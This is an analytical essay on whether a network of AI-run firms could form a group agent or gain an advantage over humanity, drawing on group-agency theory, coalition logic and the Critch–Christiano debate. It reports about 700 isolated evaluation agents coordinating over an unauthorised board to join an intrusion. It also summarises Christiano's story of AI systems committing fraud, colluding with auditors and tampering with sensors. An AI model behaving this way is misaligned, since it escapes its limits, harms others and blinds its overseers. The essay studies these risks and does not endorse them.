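Nobody has to set out to create a group agent. Daniel Shussett's encyclopaedia entry *Group Agency* reports that List and Pettit, in their book, allow for group agents without a joint intention in certain circumstances, and for members who are unaware of one another, as in a terrorist cell. Pettit thinks people can't form a group agent unknowingly because they can answer for what they do, but that reason doesn't obviously apply to software. So perhaps competition could shape a group of AI-run firms into something like an ant colony.

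The web could become a group agent only if groups of firms succeeded or failed as groups. Imagine two blocs, each with ten firms, all the same size. Some firms hold back from overusing the water, soil and power that their bloc shares. For each firm that holds back at the start, every firm in its bloc grows by an extra 10 per cent over a decade, but holding back reduces a firm's own growth by 20 percentage points. The table shows the share of capital owned by firms that hold back.

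| | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Both blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| After a decade | 78% | 17% | 53% |

Firms that hold back lose ground to the others inside each bloc, but they gain ground overall because the first bloc grows by 64 per cent and the second by only 16 per cent. This advantage would disappear if firms moved freely between the blocs until both had the same mix. Even with fixed membership it would not last, because the firms that don't hold back keep gaining within the first bloc. Selection would go on favouring restraint only if successful blocs founded new blocs like themselves before the advantage was lost. AI-run firms might manage this better than human alliances do, since they can copy their software exactly.

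Selection of this kind could give a bloc a stable goal and reliable ways of pursuing it. It would not by itself give the bloc a way to speak as a group, so the bloc might defend its water supply but be unable to promise anything about it. It would also create several competing blocs. Selection among groups can't turn the web as a whole into an agent, because there is only one web, with no rivals to outgrow and no offspring.

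### Who makes a group agent?

Pettit holds that a group doesn't start out as an agent but has to be made into one. Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013) asks who does this, since a group that isn't yet an agent can't act and so can't make itself one.

Townsend illustrates the difficulty with a television station that asks three viewers whether to show Olympic diving in place of one of two programmes. Two want the diving, but two want to keep the first programme and two want to keep the second. These majorities have the same pattern as the directors' votes on the factory, yet nobody would say the viewers had contradicted themselves. They merely disagreed, and a different pair formed each majority. Inconsistent votes seem to be a problem only for a group that already counts as a unit.

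Pettit can reply that directors differ from viewers because they have a common purpose. Each director intends that they run the company together, believes that the others intend the same, and can see that contradictory decisions will get in the way. These are all attitudes of individuals, so no group agent has to exist beforehand. Townsend accepts that this explains why the directors feel a need to be consistent, but denies that it explains how they can meet that need. He thinks that to reason as a group, they would have to make themselves into parts of somebody else's thinking, and he doubts that anyone can intend this. He compares it to discovering by accident that one's partner is having an affair, which a person can hope for but can't plan, because a planned discovery wouldn't be accidental.

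This comparison seems too strong. Two people can agree to let an arbitrator settle their disputes, each knowing that they will accept the ruling but not what it will be. Directors who adopt a straw vote do much the same. They plan their own conduct, including what they will do when the vote goes against them, and they remain agents when they carry out the plan. Once the procedure works, the company has views it did not have before. The founders needed to be able to act together, as the people on the beach did, but the company did not have to help found itself.

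The objection matters even less for the web, because something other than the group would usually turn it into an agent: an owner who buys up firms, a supplier that starts to coordinate its customers, or selection. Townsend's own tentative proposal may be more relevant. He suggests that whether a group counts as a person depends partly on how others treat it, much as people can become trustworthy by being trusted. A government that didn't want to deal with a thousand firms separately might insist on a single representative for all of them. The firms would then have a reason to appoint one and agree on what the representative should say. Treating the web as an agent would not make it one, because the firms would still need a way to respond as a group, but it could prompt them to set up the procedures they lack.

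### Automated corporations and agent markets

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI agents could quite readily form coherent group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with representations and motives distinct from those of their members. People might design these systems on purpose, or the systems might emerge from a market in AI services. The report counts the coordination of many agents as one of four routes by which AI might surpass large human organisations.

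The report supports its claim about corporations by citing List and Pettit and drawing an analogy with human institutions, such as a research institute that solves problems no single scholar could. The analogy is reasonable, since an automated corporation would keep what makes a human company an agent. The claim about markets has less support. Genewein and colleagues argue that if specialised AIs are more efficient, the pressure to specialise will force them to coordinate, and that group agency "may easily emerge" from this. But specialised firms already coordinate through prices, as they do in the tin market, without a common goal or voice.

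The same passage describes economies of AI agents that use auctions and price signals to allocate resources at unprecedented speed, perhaps in ways that no participant understands. That collective ability might well deserve to be called superintelligent, but an economy that had it would not necessarily have goals.

According to the report, specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, and their gains often come from doing many things at once rather than from dividing work by skill. The report leaves open whether a group of identical models can achieve more together than its members could separately.

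### What groups of AI agents have done

Experiments show that such groups can develop habits that none of their members has. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*) repeatedly paired language-model agents from populations of 24 or more. Both agents in a pair chose a name from a list and earned a reward if they matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations converged on one name. Some names won far more often than chance would predict, even when single agents with no history showed no preference between them. This is a clear example of aggregate agency, because the population had a predictable bias that no agent was trying to produce, though the population did nothing but settle on names.

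Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure when a collection of agents becomes something more integrated. Each agent picked a number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Without further instructions, they showed little coordinated alignment. Giving each agent a personality made them differ in stable ways. Also telling them to think about what the others might do led them to complement one another in pursuit of the common goal. The researcher's prompts therefore made the agents act more like a team. Even the best groups had only the one task the researcher had chosen, and no procedure for taking on another.

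A far larger case arose by accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

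Copies of a model that merely acted alike would not have needed so many messages. The number of messages suggests at least shared agency, in which agents learn what others are doing and fit their own actions to it. The agents lack a common mind, but some accounts of shared agency don't require one. According to Shussett, the philosopher J. David Velleman holds that people can make commitments in speech or writing and share them by making them public. Posts on a message board fit that description well.

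Whether the 700 were also a group agent depends partly on the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a view on which people who act together always constitute a group that literally has intentions, so shared agency would be enough. Spiegel would say that there were only individual agents who had synchronised. Pettit's account requires a settled way of choosing new aims, resolving disagreements and binding those who disagree, and we can't tell from the numbers whether the agents had one. About 500 agents on the same board did not join the attack. That is compatible with the 700 who did being a group agent, but it is also what one would expect if each agent read the messages and decided for itself.

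## Can a web that is not an agent hold an advantage?

Grey squirrels came to Britain from North America in the nineteenth century and have since replaced red squirrels in most of England and Wales. They get more food out of the same woods, and many carry a virus that kills reds but rarely harms greys. The greys had an advantage, although no squirrel set out to replace the reds and squirrels have no organisation that could have planned it. So a web of firms might hold an advantage over humanity without being an agent. Whether it does depends on what "advantage" means. Writers on AI risk use the word, and phrases like "the upper hand", in at least four senses.

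"Advantage" sometimes means power, an agent's ability to get what it wants even if others resist. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is the most extreme form of this power. A firm can have power over a supplier or a town, but the web can't because it has no goals.

They may instead mean joint ability. A set of agents has joint ability for an outcome if some combination of their actions secures it whatever everyone else does. The members have to be agents, since they choose between actions, but the set itself doesn't have to be one. A city's bus drivers could together stop its buses even if they had no union and had never met.

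A kind of thing has a selective edge when it spreads faster than another and takes a growing share, as the squirrels did. Suppose AI-run firms own 1 per cent of the world's business capital and grow by 30 per cent a year, while human-run firms grow by 3 per cent. AI-run firms would own half of the capital after about 20 years. If they grew by only 10 per cent, it would take about 70. AI-run firms would have this edge as a kind, even if many of them went bankrupt along the way. The edge need not hurt human-run firms, which would be about 80 per cent larger after the 20 years in the first case. The red squirrels suffered because they needed the same woods, and Critch's firms use the same land and water as people do.

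Finally, people may mean only that one side can't prevent an outcome, which we can call helplessness. A village can be helpless against a landslide. There has to be somebody who would stop the outcome if they could, but whatever causes it doesn't have to be an agent or contain any. Someone who argues that the AIs will have the upper hand because people won't be able to stop them is inferring power from helplessness, and needs to defend that step.

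### What a set of firms could do together

The logician Marc Pauly introduced a formal language for joint ability, called coalition logic, in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002). Every agent chooses one of the actions available to it, and all the choices together determine an outcome. Let C be any set of agents, and let X be a set of outcomes, such as all those in which a city has no electricity. Write s for a combination of actions by the members of C, t for a combination of actions by everyone else, and o(s, t) for the outcome. Then C can secure X if

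there is an s such that, for every t, o(s, t) is in X.

For example, suppose a city has three power companies and needs any two of them running to keep the lights on. Any two companies can cause a blackout by shutting down, or keep the lights on by staying open, whatever the third does. A single company can't guarantee either result. Pauly calls a group like these two companies a coalition, but its members need not have agreed on anything.

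The definition implies that if C can secure X, so can every larger set that includes C. For example, the two power companies and the city's pastry chefs together can still cause the blackout, because the companies' part of the plan works whatever the chefs do.

The web of firms therefore has a great deal of joint ability, but so does almost any large set of people. The more than one billion people born on a Tuesday could close most of the world's airports tomorrow by walking onto the runways. Nobody worries about this, because they have no such plan and no way to make one. It may be true in the same sense that the firms could together deprive us of water, but by itself that is no more alarming.

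Coalition logic can also exaggerate what separate groups could do together. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three assumptions in it: that every group always has some joint action available, that everyone's choices together lead to a single outcome, and that two groups with no members in common can always combine their actions. The last assumption often fails for competing firms. For example, either of two rival steelmakers could buy the last load of ore on the market, but they can't both buy it.

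Even if a winning combination exists, the members may not be able to find it. Hawke (2017), in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, illustrates this with two generals whose armies overlook an enemy fortress. Neither army is strong enough alone, but a simultaneous attack is certain to succeed. Both generals know this and want to win, but they can't send messages and haven't agreed on a time. In Pauly's logic they can secure victory, since attacking together at, say, noon would guarantee it. Hawke says they can't, though they might win by luck. In another version they can talk, but they will win only if they attack when the guard changes, and neither knows when that is.

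Hawke defines a stricter kind of ability than Pauly's for two agents who can't communicate. Suppose the generals can win only at dawn. Each can rule out any other time, so both will attack at dawn. If dusk would work equally well, one may attack at dawn and the other at dusk. They can secure the harder goal but not the easier one, which is impossible in Pauly's logic. So a web of firms with many ways to defeat a regulator isn't necessarily better placed than one with a single obvious way. Copies of the same AI model might do better than the generals when both times would work, because they would probably choose the same one.

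Communication may not be enough either. Hawke's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two accomplices does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Even if they could talk, they might still betray each other. Hawke says they need binding commitments to a common goal. Unlike a company, a web of firms can't make such commitments, so contracts and cartels among the firms would do more to make their joint ability usable than faster communication would.

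### When neither side can get its way

Suppose regulators can close one sector, energy or chips, and AI-run firms can move their business into one of the two. Both sides decide at the same time. The web survives if the firms move into the sector that stays open.

| | Firms move into energy | Firms move into chips |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators close energy | The web closes | The web survives |
| Regulators close chips | The web survives | The web closes |

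The regulators can't guarantee that the web closes, because the firms may have moved into the other sector. But the firms can't guarantee that it survives either. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, describes this situation using matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Wang uses "full inability" for the position of a group that can force neither an outcome nor its opposite. The regulators and the firms are both in that position, though together they could bring about either result.

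Even if humanity can't stop the web, the firms may not be able to keep it going. Regulators can't close the web if, for every closure, some move escapes it, but the firms can keep it going only if a single move escapes every closure. If the firms can guarantee that the web survives, however, nobody else can guarantee that it closes.

The order of events can determine which side is able to control the outcome. If regulators have to publish a closure before it takes effect, the firms can respond by moving into the other sector. Laws are usually published in advance, so the firms may well have this ability in practice. But the regulators could gain the advantage instead by watching where the firms invest before deciding what to close.

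Neither side is as powerless as "full inability" suggests. If the regulators toss a coin, they have a 50 per cent chance of closing the web, whatever the firms do. If a closure is final and they can try once a year, the web has a 1 in 32 chance of lasting five years. But the example assumes that all the firms move together. If half of them were in each sector, part of the web would survive any single closure. Firms might end up spread out like this without ever consulting one another. A web without a head office would then be harder to close than a company with one.

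### What firms can do and what they will do

Suppose the thousand firms that each earn 10 by pumping a unit of water no longer face a fine. The river runs dry if they pump more than 900 units in total, but they can move to another river afterwards. Any 901 of them can run the river dry, and any 100 can save it by not pumping. The thousand together can therefore secure either result, which Wang calls full control. But each firm earns 10 more by pumping, whatever the others do, so they will all pump and the river will run dry.

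We can't predict what the firms will do from their joint ability alone, because that ability doesn't depend on what they want. If a government taxed each unit of water at 11, the firms could still dry up the river, but none of them would pump. We also need to know what each firm gains from each choice.

Firms may also bring about an outcome they could not force. If a government has inspectors who can shut off the pumps, the firms can't guarantee that the river will run dry. But if the government never sends the inspectors because it doesn't want to lose the jobs, the river runs dry anyway. In this case people aren't even helpless, since they could prevent the outcome.

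Logicians also disagree about which group brings about a result. Some hold that if a group brings something about, so does every larger group that includes it, while others hold that no larger group does. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, finds both views too extreme. He proposes that a group brings about a result when ties of assistance connect all its members. One member assists another when it ensures that the other will succeed if it tries, and the other does try.

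This test separates what the firms in the web make from the damage they do. A motor supplier ensures that a robot maker succeeds in building its robots, so the two bring about the robots together. But no firm is trying to dry up the river, so no firm can assist another in doing it. By the same test, the pastry chefs weren't among those who brought about the blackout, unless they helped. The test doesn't settle who should pay for the damage to the river, since people are often liable for damage they weren't trying to cause.

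### Power that nobody holds

Political theorists argued about harm without a culprit long before anyone worried about AI-run firms. In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer losing his land asks whom he can shoot. The tractor driver explains that his orders come from the bank, that the bank's come from the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot. The title of Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes's 2008 debate, *Nobody to Shoot?*, alludes to this scene. Hayward thinks power can lie in social arrangements that limit what people can do. Lukes wants to reserve the word for agents who could have acted differently and whom we can hold responsible.

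Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) argues that agents can exercise power without winning an open conflict, for example by preventing an issue from coming up. He draws on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel was by far the largest employer, waited until 1962, although the company had said little on the subject. Lukes can still attribute power to U.S. Steel, because it could have supported controls. The same reasoning applies to a large AI-run firm whose town depends on it, but not to the web of firms, because the web never had a choice to make.

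Keith Dowding's *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991) also attributes power only to agents, but suggests that some who look powerful are instead lucky. Governments need a growing economy, so they often do what business owners want without any lobbying. Dowding calls such owners systematically lucky, because they get what they want because of their position in society. In one version of Critch's story, countries loosen their rules to attract AI-run firms, and the firms could benefit in the same way. The web itself can't be lucky in this sense because, unlike the firms, it doesn't want anything.

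Dowding also warns against the blame fallacy, the assumption that if some people are powerless, somebody else must be making them so. The closure case is a counterexample, because the regulators can't get their way, yet nobody has power over the result.

Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, comes closer to accepting power without a holder. In *States and Markets* (1988) she distinguishes relational power, the power to get others to do something, from structural power, the power to shape the framework within which they have to act. An agent can hold structural power, as a country does when everyone else needs its currency for trade. But in *The Retreat of the State* (1996) Strange argues that world markets have become more powerful than states, and that some of the authority states lost has gone to nobody. On this view, one side can lose power without another side gaining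 it.

According to *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the blogger Scott Alexander used the name "ascended economy" for a network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger described such an economy as non-agentic and created by market forces.

Arash Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021) explains how much power individual firms can have without the web having any. He argues that social power is primarily an agent's power to bring about outcomes, often with other people's help, and that this doesn't always involve power over the people who help. An AI-run construction firm might be able to dam a river because dozens of suppliers would sell it what it needs, even though it couldn't give any of them orders. This power comes from the firm's place in the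 web, but the firm itself decides whether to build the dam.

Strange's usage is harmless as shorthand for bond traders' effect on a government's budget. It becomes misleading if we then ask what the market will demand next, since only an agent can make demands. For the same reason, it is safer to say that people are helpless against the web than that the web has power over them.

### Gradual disempowerment

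The best-known account of humanity losing out without anyone taking over is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI systems coordinated to seek power. In the paper's account, these three systems serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because the systems need people.

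In their example, a cup of coffee is easy to buy because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and buyers have money because their own work is worth something. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and the share of output paid to labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and production would respond less to what people want.

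Governments also depend on people, as taxpayers and as soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens. A state that taxed AI-run firms and defended itself with AI systems would have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

People might try to use one of these systems to protect themselves from another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy coffee, but they now depend on a state that doesn't depend on them. This gives the state economic leverage over them.

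The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but have a shrinking say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. The human-run firms that grow by 3 per cent a year while others grow by 30 are relatively disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues define disempowered people as those who can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. People can be disempowered in this sense even if nobody else can do these things either, though in some versions of the claim a state or a company does end up with power over them.

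Some later writing blurs this distinction. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes an equilibrium in which people keep their voting rights but actual power has "migrated to optimization processes" that are indifferent to them. "Migrated" suggests that power has to end up somewhere. But if voters can no longer change a policy, perhaps nobody else can either.

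*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Coffee drinkers, for example, get their coffee without controlling the coffee trade. The paper also reports Bales's distinction between three forms of disempowerment: domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get desirable things; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Domination requires an agent, but a web of firms that is not an agent could still incapacitate people, for example by using up the water.

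According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who survive are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. People often hand over decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take back authority. An investor who lets a fund manager choose her shares has little day-to-day influence over them, but she can close the account.

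Most replies to Kulveit and colleagues express doubt that people would let themselves lose the means of recovery. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) accepts that all humans could lose influence if AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their makers didn't want, and that a few people might gain extreme power. But its guess is that, without misalignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as those two dangers. According to the paper, the crucial question is whether the pressure to compete viciously would be stronger than people's self-interested reasons to keep some control.

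A firm's owner has such a reason, since she drinks water too, and if her software obeys her she can tell it to stop pumping. But if 999 other firms carry on, she loses her profit and the river still runs dry. Kulveit and colleagues stress this kind of pressure, which doesn't require any software to disobey. But a thousand owners with obedient software could tell it to negotiate a limit on pumping, and AI systems might do this faster than human lawyers. So obedient AI makes it easier to avoid disaster but doesn't guarantee that the owners will. The estimate of ten times is a guess. If a few people did gain extreme power, they would hold an advantage of the ordinary kind over everyone else.

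Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts like this one leave out society's resistance. Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar paper by Kasirzadeh, describe many feedback loops, but in his view they describe only loops that make matters worse. He expects political movements and conflict to change the course of events or reverse it. He adds that beliefs about AI can themselves affect what happens, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

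This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default future. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but mostly cases in which it fails or shifts the problem elsewhere. Jedlička also cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. That may be right about an army deciding whether to buy a weapon, but competing firms each decide for themselves, and those that don't adopt a technology may lose their business to those that do.

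The argument depends on social systems being aligned with people well enough for people to notice and correct mistakes. A 2026 post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, suggests that this may already be untrue. Kulveit and colleagues say they don't claim that the alignment is complete. If it is much weaker than they assume, people have less to lose but are also less able to respond.

### Humanity is not an agent either

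Humanity, the supposed loser, has no more claim to be an agent than the web does. It has no procedure for forming a common view, and nobody can make promises on its behalf. The United Nations may be a group agent, but it represents governments, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block a binding decision. So humanity as a whole never had power over the world in the sense of getting what it wanted. People had joint ability, and they had a great deal of influence, spread unevenly among them.

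Humans don't all end up on the same side. In Critch's story, governments find that a shutdown would mean civil war, and their opponents would include the people who depend on the firms to survive. Some people would own shares in the firms, and some governments would be earning large revenues from them.

Even if no single human, state or firm can stop the web, all people together might be able to. Early in Critch's story, the web would end if every government seized the firms' factories on the same day and every customer bought elsewhere. People would then have the joint ability to stop the web but, like Hawke's generals, no way to use it. A treaty might not solve this. If the firms would move to any country that stayed out, a ban would have to be worldwide, so any government could make it fail but none could ensure its success alone. Wang finds the same pattern in a board that needs unanimous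 consent.

Later in the story, once people can't live without the firms, even a perfectly united humanity might be unable to stop the web. From outside, this could look like the earlier situation, since governments fail to act in both. But a treaty with inspections and shared penalties could still work in the earlier situation, because it would give governments a reason to act together, whereas it would come too late once people depend on the firms.

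People might ask AI systems to help them coordinate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, whereas Kulveit's follow-up post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, criticises researchers who would leave the whole problem to future aligned AIs. The post describes this plan as one in which people stay in control by doing exactly what the AIs tell them. That description is a little unfair, because someone who follows a doctor's advice is still in control if she can ask another doctor. Governments that took advice from AI systems would likewise stay in control only if they could check the advice or turn it down, and that would be harder if every government consulted the same model.

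## Is the web's advantage anything more than that of its firms?

If the web isn't an agent, a sceptic can ask why we should mention it at all. If the firms do what their owners want, the owners keep whatever the firms gain, and any strategic advantage is theirs. If the firms ignore their owners, each firm has failed individually, and the remedy is software that follows instructions. Either way, the web seems to add nothing to a full description of its firms.

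In 2021 Paul Christiano raised much the same objection in the comments on Andrew Critch's post. They never settled it, but their exchange shows what would have to be true for the web to matter.

### Where would a loyal firm go wrong?

A firm is loyal, as the term is used here, if its software does what the owners want, all things considered. AI researchers call such software aligned. Christiano points out that a loyal firm would be as automated as any other, join the same network of trade, produce about as efficiently and reinvest most of its earnings. So the boom in Critch's story is no sign of trouble, because it doesn't show who gets the proceeds. Christiano asks at what point a loyal firm would use its resources against its shareholders. He argues that if food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. And if all the firms were heading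 for a disaster that none of them wanted, a loyal chief executive would explain this to the board.

Critch replies that the board will have given up those conversations. At first the AI chief executive checks its plans with the board regularly, and the board corrects it. These checks slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI may even warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Each board wants the others to stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Critch considers the AI highly aligned, since it is following an instruction to hurry.

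Christiano considers this a central example of misalignment. He hopes alignment research will prevent systems that keep their owners content from day to day while drifting away from what those owners want. Another commenter suspected that the two men were picturing different checks. If a small team could do the checking in a couple of days, the software starts out only slightly misaligned and the rush causes the damage. Christiano's description fits better if the checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the software.

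They also disagree about whether small faults matter. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and notes that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This is a fair warning about a million decisions that build on one another with nobody correcting them, but a much weaker one if the software notices its mistakes or the owners can still take back control.

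Critch expects firms that aim only to acquire more to win out over firms whose owners also want other things. Christiano thinks this would happen very slowly. He estimates that if he saved 95 per cent and everyone else saved 99 per cent, his share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his case. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a very small share of such an economy.

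Critch accepts that the long-run cost is tiny but worries about the early years. He imagines two cultures that both want to preserve human values. One develops a subculture that cares only about efficiency, which makes its host productive enough to threaten the other culture, which then copies it. The two subcultures cooperate well with each other and together overwhelm their hosts. Christiano asks why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold it. Critch answers that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is possible, but it is ordinary business and doesn't need a shared aim. Christiano has the better argument here, because the story gives the firms no reason to favour one another over everyone else.

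### Christiano's own story

Christiano published a failure story in April 2021 in which AI systems come to run factories, investments and defence. People can no longer follow what the systems do, so they judge them by results. In early scandals, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. People respond by training the systems against each kind of fraud and by adding more sensors, more audits and audits of the auditors. This works for years. Eventually machines tamper with the sensors, the reports show only good news, and the people are dead or powerless.

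Christiano's story also has no single villain, and its systems compete with one another throughout. Yet Christiano insists that every machine in it is misaligned, because each is trying to produce results that people will judge to be good in hindsight, which is different from trying to help them. So the failure doesn't come from well-meaning machines getting in one another's way. If the firms in Critch's web are like this, we can describe what went wrong one firm at a time.

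But competition also matters a good deal in Christiano's story. People in it are frightened, and at one stage they still understand enough to shut the whole thing down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for a newsletter on AI alignment, found them very similar. Critch's story presents the disaster mainly as a failure to coordinate and Christiano's as a failure of alignment, but in Shah's view neither would be very plausible if people fixed either problem. He leaned slightly towards alignment as the better use of a technical researcher's time, but thought it mattered more which subject the researcher found interesting.

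If Shah is right, the objection doesn't establish that talk of the web is redundant. A complete account of the firms may leave out what the web contributes, just as a complete account of the spark that starts a house fire leaves out the dry timber the fire also needs.

### A hundred loyal firms

Shah's view also allows for a case in which every firm is loyal and the owners still lose. Suppose 100 people live around a lake and each owns one firm. If a firm expands, its owner gains 3, but the pollution makes each of the 100 owners, including her, lose 0.05. The table shows how one owner fares.

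| Other firms that expand | If her firm expands | If her firm holds back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.45 | −2.5 |
| All 99 | −2 | −4.95 |

Each expansion gives the firm's owner 3 and takes a total of 5 from the 100 owners, shared equally. Expanding therefore leaves a firm's owner better off by 2.95 whatever the other firms do, so a loyal firm expands. All 100 firms reason the same way, and each owner ends at −2, though all would have stayed at 0 if no firm had expanded.

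This gives one answer to Christiano's question. None of the firms used its resources against its own owner, and each made the choice its owner would have made in its place. A commenter in the same discussion objected that firms pursue a high share price, which doesn't help a shareholder whom the company is poisoning. In this example, the firms count the harm to their owners and still expand, so the result doesn't depend on a narrow idea of what owners want.

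Loyal software still reduces each owner's loss to 2, from the 5 each would lose if the firms expanded and kept the proceeds for themselves. Removing the remaining loss requires something besides loyalty.

### Why not make a deal?

The obvious remedy is a contract in which each owner promises to hold back if all 100 sign. If all sign, each ends at 0. An owner who refuses makes the contract fail and ends at −2, so everybody should sign. AI systems could draft the contract in minutes and monitor one another's factories. One commenter asked why the AI chief executives wouldn't independently propose such contracts to their boards. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, added that if today's loyal systems were poor at cooperating, their owners could ask them to design better ones.

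The researcher Carl Shulman made the political version of this argument. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world output of about $130 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. Governments of that size regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their advisers didn't lie to them, the leaders would know that unregulated AI was about to kill them and their families, and there would be few enough leaders to reach an agreement. Shulman expects this to look more like avoiding nuclear war than like slowing climate change. He acknowledges that this would change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers.

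Critch was less confident. In the same discussion he put at least 10 per cent on a scenario in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He put at most about 3 per cent on a takeover by a single power.

In the lake example, a deal can fail in several ways even though everyone has excellent advice. The contract that needs all 100 signatures works only if the signatories would go back to polluting when one of them left. Suppose they instead hold back whenever that is better for them as a group than everyone expanding, which is the case for any group of more than 60. If 80 have signed, an owner who leaves goes from −1 to 1.95, because the other 79 carry on without her. Owners keep leaving until only 61 remain, when one more departure would end the agreement. Each of the 61 then gets −1.95, hardly better than with no agreement,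 and each of the 39 outsiders gets 1.05.

So a good deal may depend on a credible threat, and threats can go wrong. In another of the commenters' examples, two countries leave military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but not very competent at this kind of bargaining. The systems make hair-trigger commitments, persuade their governments in good faith that this is the best strategy, and end up in a war that nobody can stop. Shulman finds it implausible that leaders would irrevocably hand over such decisions to systems that couldn't forecast the danger. He is probably right about systems far more capable than people, but before such systems exist, leaders could easily misjudge how good a system is at something it has never done.

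Some owners may also live far from the lake. They gain 3 from expanding and lose nothing from pollution. If there are 20 such owners, the other 80 can pay them 3 each not to expand, which costs each payer only 0.75. With more than 40 such owners, the payments would cost the others more than the pollution does, so no deal is possible. A web could reach this point gradually, as more of it came to belong to people or software that don't need clean water.

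The people who suffer may not own firms. Suppose 900 other people live by the lake, and each expansion lowers every resident's payoff by only 0.02. If all the firms expand, each owner ends at 1 and each of the 900 ends at −2. The owners have nothing to negotiate about among themselves. The 900 could still stop them by paying each owner a little over 1. Each of the 900 would pay about 0.11, far less than the 2 they each lose to pollution. But if AI systems have replaced their labour, they may not have the money, and then neither loyal firms nor perfect bargaining would protect them.

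### Swapping the members

The objection hasn't won, even though this arithmetic refers only to owners and their choices and not to an extra thing called the web. An idea that Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed around 1990 helps to explain why. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass where it gave way, but if that molecule had been elsewhere, another would have done the same, because the water was boiling. The temperature doesn't strike the glass, but it more or less ensures that some molecule will. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, and they call an account that cites it a program explanation. The story of the one molecule leaves out something this explanation includes, which is that removing the molecule would not have saved the flask.

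We can try the same thing on the lake by changing the members and seeing what happens.

| Change | Firms that expand | How the owners end |
|---|---|---|
| New owners with the same gains and losses | 100 | −2 each |
| 40 owners hold back on principle | 60 | −3 for the principled, 0 for the rest |
| A fee of 3 for each expansion | None | 0 each |
| A contract that needs all 100 signatures | None | 0 each |

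"They were competing over a shared lake" is a good explanation because of the first row. We could replace any owner, or all of them, without changing the outcome. A list of the 100 decisions would be accurate, but it would suggest that different people might have done better.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives two explanations of the catastrophe that divide in this way, one based on the many agents and the other on the pressure to compete. Critch calls the matching remedies, better agents and weaker competition, both valuable and arguably necessary. The table shows what can happen with better agents alone. The principled owners reduce the total damage, but they end up poorer than everyone else, and in a longer game they would have less and less wealth to hold back with. The fee works on anyone who cares about money, but only if somebody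 can collect it.

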